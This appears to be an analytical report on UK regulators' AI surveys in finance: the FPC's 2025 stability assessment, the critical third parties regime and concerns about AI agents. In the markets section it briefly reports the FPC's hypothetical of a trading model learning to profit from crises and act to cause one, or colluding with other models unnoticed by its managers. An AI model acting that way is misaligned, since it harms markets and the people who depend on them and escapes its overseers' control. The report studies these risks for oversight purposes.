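Most firms have formal arrangements for governing AI. In 2024 the regulators listed 16 frameworks, controls and processes, and over half of firms had nine or more of them specifically for AI. The most common was a person accountable for the AI framework, which 84% of firms using AI had. The proportion of firms with AI principles, guidelines or something similar rose from 67% in 2022 to 82% in 2024 and 94% in 2026, though the question's wording and the respondents changed between surveys.

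In 2024, 72% of firms using or planning to use AI held executives accountable for use cases and their outputs, 64% developers and data scientists, and 57% the business staff who used the system. Most firms named three or more people or bodies as accountable. Dividing the work this way can be sensible, but it may be unclear who should act when a bought-in system fails, especially if no developer at the firm worked on it.

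Banks have long managed model risk by keeping a list of their models and having people who did not build a model test it before use. Those testers may need to know how the developers chose the data and what they tried first, but a supplier may regard this information as a trade secret. In 2026, 54% of respondents had difficulty applying model risk management principles to suppliers' models, the most common governance problem, and 49% had difficulty overseeing systems that third parties provided or heavily influenced. Firms also described this as an obstacle to buying AI. Limited transparency was a major constraint for 34%, behind information security and operational resilience at 40%.

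Firms can partly get around a supplier's secrecy by checking a model's results. In the 2022 case studies, firms most often validated a model by comparing its results with a benchmark, and in 63% of cases they compared them with those of a model that did not use machine learning. A bank that buys a fraud detector, for example, can run its old system alongside it and investigate the payments on which the two disagree. The comparison is less useful for a system that drafts letters, because there is often no single correct answer.

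Checks before launch are also not enough on their own. A fraud model can do well in testing and then get steadily worse as criminals change their methods, and a supplier may alter its model after the bank has approved it. According to DIGIT, only about half of the firms that completed the full 2026 survey reported ongoing monitoring. Similar shares reported periodic reviews and leakage testing, which most likely means checking whether a system reveals confidential data.

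This seems to conflict with the 2024 survey, in which 88% of firms using AI reported monitoring their models' performance with accuracy and related measures. Firms probably haven't abandoned monitoring in two years. A firm that measured accuracy once a year could have counted towards the 88% without claiming to monitor its models continuously, and newer generative systems are harder to score. The 2026 figure may even be too high, because firms that complete a long voluntary questionnaire from their regulators are probably more careful than average.

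## How the Financial Policy Committee used the surveys in 2025

The FPC looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, and it described how AI might create them in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), published on 9 April. For example, the system could become more fragile if banks all relied on the same model, even if each bank managed its own AI carefully. The committee used the 2024 survey's definition of AI and cited the survey's results at several points, but much of its evidence came from supervisors, traders and international bodies. It considered what could happen if firms used AI more widely and for more important decisions, and did not conclude that AI was already threatening stability.

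### The four areas of concern

The FPC expected banks and insurers to rely more on AI when deciding whom to lend to or insure, and at what price. If many of them used the same open-source component or data set and it contained an error, they could all underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply. The eventual losses could make several large lenders reduce lending at the same time, leaving households and businesses short of credit. The FPC compared this to the 2008 crisis, when lenders collectively mispriced risk.

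The survey contributed little to this part of the assessment beyond the general finding that many firms only partly understood their AI. The FPC relied on supervisors for its account of lending. They found that using AI to manage credit risk was still at an early stage overall, although some firms used gradient boosting to pre-screen applicants, score applications, set prices and decide how much to put aside for bad loans. Insurers already used AI widely in pricing. Citing the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the FPC said that tracking devices, common in motor insurance, might spread to other kinds of policy.

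In financial markets, the FPC was mainly concerned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions. Funds that trained similar models on the same data might all buy the same bonds with borrowed money. A fall in the price could then force them to sell, which would lower the price further and force more sales. Companies and the government would find it harder or more expensive to borrow. The FPC also considered the risk that a trading model might learn that it profits from crises and act in ways that cause one, or collude with other models without its managers noticing.

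Hardly any of this came from the survey. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had found that over half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms related to AI, and that market participants it asked about generative AI mentioned herding more than any other risk. The Bank's contacts at hedge funds and at firms that trade with their own money said they were experimenting with neural networks that could trade with minimal human involvement, but that the networks in use mostly followed set rules with a person in the loop. Many markets had too little good data to train autonomous networks, which could behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions.

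The FPC also said that AI might make markets safer, because better risk management could leave fewer funds exposed to forced sales and more customised investments could make portfolios less alike.

The survey was most useful to the FPC on suppliers. If many firms ran their customer services on a few bought-in models, an outage at one supplier could stop them all from making urgent payments. The FPC pointed to July 2024, when a flawed CrowdStrike security update disrupted banks and payment services around the world. It also repeated, almost word for word, the survey report's view that growing complexity and cheaper outsourcing would make firms depend more on suppliers. The main evidence for this was the rise in third-party use cases since 2022, which shows that firms were buying more AI but not that complexity or cost was the reason. The FPC did not quote the top three suppliers' shares of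 the cloud, model and data markets, although these were the survey's most direct evidence of concentration.

AI could also help criminals attack banks more often and more skilfully. If many banks used models with the same weakness, the same attack could work against all of them, and a successful attack on one might make customers lose confidence in others. The FPC drew on the National Cyber Security Centre's work on attackers, the Bank's separate survey of systemic risks and the 2024 AI survey. It wrote that firms ranked cybersecurity near the top of AI risks. It could have put this more strongly, because respondents had ranked cybersecurity first among systemic risks.

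### How the survey's figures changed

The FPC's chart of AI uses adds together the firms already using AI for a purpose and those planning to within three years. The Bank of England's survey report makes it possible to separate them:

| Use | Already using | Planning to | FPC's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 41% | 31% | 72% |
| Fraud detection | 33% | 31% | 64% |
| Customer support | 26% | 36% | 62% |
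| Cybersecurity | 37% | 25% | 62% |

The 26% and 25% were calculated by subtraction, so rounding could put them off by a percentage point. Customer support and cybersecurity are level in the chart, but far more firms were already using AI for cybersecurity, and most of the customer support figure is planned use.

The FPC labelled the chart correctly, and including firms' plans was reasonable in an assessment of future risks. But it put the chart under a heading about how AI was "already helping" firms, so a hurried reader could easily take 72% as the share already using AI for internal processes. The distinction matters to anyone quoting the figure, but makes little difference to the FPC's argument, which does not depend on how many firms were already using AI in this way.

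The FPC also wrote that "around half" of respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used. This is a fair summary of an imprecise survey figure. The FPC rounded up slightly from 46%. It also applied the figure to a different group, which matters slightly more, because the 46% excluded firms with no plans to use AI and represents only about 39% of all respondents. On the other hand, up to two thirds of the firms using or planning to use AI lacked complete understanding, depending on what the fifth that reported neither partial nor complete understanding answered.

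The most misleading change is in a footnote, where the FPC wrote that 55% of use cases had some form of *autonomous* decision-making. The survey found that 55% had some degree of *automated* decision-making, which can include a program that rejects any card payment above a limit and sends the customer to a member of staff. Few people would call that autonomous, and the FPC itself used the word for AI that is more than an assistive tool. The footnote supports a sentence about firms increasingly using AI this way in the future, so readers could think that more than half of use cases were already close to that.

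The FPC reported in the same footnote that only 2% of use cases were fully autonomous, which makes the rewording less misleading. It also wrote elsewhere that AI agents were not yet widespread, and its conclusions would have been the same with the original word. The rewording mainly makes the FPC's report a poor source for the 55% figure.

### What the survey could not measure

The regulators can use a questionnaire to find out whether a firm uses AI, what for, and who supplies it. They can also combine the answers to see whether many firms name the same supplier. Correlated trading is much harder to detect this way because it depends on what firms do at the same moment.

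Suppose ten funds each report using an AI model, built in-house, to decide when to sell government bonds. If a fall in prices makes every model sell £100 million of bonds, the market has to absorb £1 billion of sales at once. If five models sell and five buy the same amount, their trades cancel out. The funds would give the same survey answers in both cases. Asking about suppliers would not help much, because trading firms tend to build their own models, and models built separately can still behave alike if they are trained on the same prices.

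Regulators would need data on firms' positions over time to tell the two cases apart. But position data alone would not show whether AI caused the funds to sell together, since human traders also panic together. The FPC noted that firms use AI as one input among many, so its effects may not be obvious in market data. The survey can help by identifying where firms use AI, which position data cannot do.

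The survey also reached few investment firms, and the regulators' list of sectors did not mention firms that trade with their own money. The FPC had to ask such firms directly.

Estimating losses would require still more information. For a fire sale, it would require details such as how much the funds had borrowed and how far prices fall for each £1 billion sold. For a supplier's outage, it would require details such as how many payments would fail, how long the outage would last and how many firms had a backup. Firms' materiality ratings give a rough idea of which systems matter, but adding up "high" ratings doesn't produce an amount in pounds.

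### The monitoring plan

The FPC did not propose new rules in April 2025. It planned to monitor AI more closely first, so that it could judge whether further measures were necessary and when. The survey was one of its sources for three of the four areas:

| Area | What the FPC wanted from the survey | Other current sources |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' and insurers' decisions | Whether AI is a key input to decisions such as underwriting | Supervisors, authorities in other countries |
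| Financial markets | Whether AI informs key trading decisions | Traders, supervisors, data on prices and positions, outside research |
| AI suppliers | How much AI third parties implement | Suppliers' market shares, supervisors |
| Cyber threats | Nothing listed | An industry taskforce, supervisors, a G7 group of cyber experts |

The gap in the last row is probably sensible, because the survey measures how worried firms are about attacks, not how many they suffer. It is still surprising, since the FPC had just cited the survey on cyber risk.

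For the next survey, the FPC wanted more replies from underrepresented sectors and questions that would stay relevant to financial stability as the technology changed. It also listed other possible sources, including incident reporting, in which firms would tell regulators when AI went wrong. The FPC was also interested in near misses, which firms have little reason to publicise. Another possible source was a system-wide exercise. The Bank had already run one, in which it asked banks, insurers and funds how they would respond to a market shock and studied the combined effect. A version that included AI could test for correlated selling, which a questionnaire about adoption cannot do.

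A weakness of the plan is that the FPC did not say what would make it act. It wrote that greater correlation in markets might require changes to its work on borrowing by funds, and that reliance on common models might require different oversight, but it gave no threshold for either. A sensible threshold would have been hard to choose in 2025, but without one the FPC could always decide to wait for another survey.

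### How far the 2026 survey met these aims

The 2026 survey drew more replies than the 2024 survey, but 105 firms completed it in full, fewer than the 118 that replied in 2024. The new respondents also may not have come from the sectors the FPC wanted to hear from. An open invitation is a weak way to recruit trading firms, for example, because they can ignore it.

The questions improved more clearly. Firms reported their agents' levels of independence, which avoids confusing "automated" with "autonomous". Separate questions about in-house and bought-in systems also made the results on suppliers much more informative than in 2024.

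DIGIT reported that current and planned use of agents to execute trades was at most 9%. This gave the FPC a useful limit on the risk to markets, since agents cannot be causing many fire sales if almost none are trading. But the figure excludes older trading models and does not show whether the agents that do trade would behave alike.

### Critical third parties

Policy has advanced furthest on suppliers. In 2021 the FPC recommended further measures because financial firms depended on a small number of technology companies. Parliament created the critical third parties regime in 2023, and the regulators published its rules in November 2024, the same month as the 2024 survey. The survey therefore added evidence for a regime that already existed.

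The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the Bank, PRA and FCA then oversee them jointly. According to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*, the first four designated were the British or European companies through which Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle provide their services. The designations took effect on 13 July 2026, about five years after the FPC's recommendation.

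On 17 November the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine. Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the oversight covers only specific services whose failure could harm the financial system. The government expects the list to stay short, though the law sets no limit. Financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

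In April 2025 the FPC had suggested that providers of data and AI models might one day qualify. Bloomberg supplies data, but none of the nine is mainly a developer of AI models. Microsoft and Google sell access to models, but it is unclear whether the regulators' oversight covers those models. A bank that uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic may benefit indirectly if the model runs on a supervised cloud, which should be more resilient. But the regime would not give the regulators oversight of the developer, which could still withdraw the model or release a faulty update. This gap is significant because the top three model suppliers' share of mentions grew quickly between 2022 and 2024.

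### MPs' criticism and the regulators' plans

MPs criticised the regulators over AI in 2026. The FCA's review of AI in retail finance followed in July, and Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) linked the two.

The letter that Breeden and Woods sent for the Bank and the PRA, dated 1 April, answered a government request of 28 January rather than the MPs, as A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains. Ministers had asked for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI, and for annual reports on how regulation supported innovation and growth. That request requires a regulator to explain how it will avoid holding firms back, not whether it is doing enough to protect the system.

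The plans in the letter mostly continued the approach of April 2025. The Bank and PRA would make AI a priority in supervisors' discussions with firms and run the 2026 survey. They also expected a report from the AI Consortium, a group of public bodies and companies that the Bank and FCA launched in May 2025. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the consortium would examine the risks of relying on a few model providers, and the PRA planned to refine its principles for managing model risk.

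Around the middle of 2026, according to Hedgeweek, Breeden said that AI agents could require dedicated regulation because it may become harder to base supervision on constant human oversight. The FCA has since set out its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is aimed at technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

### The FPC's assessment in November 2026

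By November 2026 the FPC was more concerned about AI agents. In the summary of its latest report, it wrote that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it was to control individual agents and groups of them. It considered cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability than it had in July.

Even so, the FPC judged that firms still made limited use of agents in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This judgement is narrower than the FPC's statement in April 2025 that agents were not widespread. The 2026 survey suggests that they are now widespread, but mostly in work that matters less to the financial system.

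The survey is consistent with this judgement but does not establish it. The 9% ceiling for sensitive activities represents about nine firms. If these were all small lenders, their agents would hardly matter to the financial system, but if they included several of the largest banks, they would be worrying. Supervisors know the firms, so they can find out which is the case.

Some of the FPC's newer concerns also fall outside the survey, which covers financial firms' own AI but does not cover agents that customers get from technology companies. Customers may soon use agents that automatically move their savings to whichever bank pays the most. If a rumour about a bank spread, thousands of agents could withdraw deposits within minutes, leaving the bank and its regulators little time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner wanted. Some financial institutions have restricted outside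 agents' access to customer accounts, and the FPC noted that it was unresolved who would be liable or pay compensation when an agent's transaction went wrong.

In the same November report, the Bank warned about the borrowing that finances AI. The survey does not measure this risk either, because it covers firms' use of AI and not their lending.

The Bank is now studying correlated trading more directly. In Project Logos, it is working with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to observe AI agents managing portfolios in simulated markets. Researchers can expose every agent to the same shock and see whether they all sell, which they could not do in a real market. The results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones that firms eventually use.
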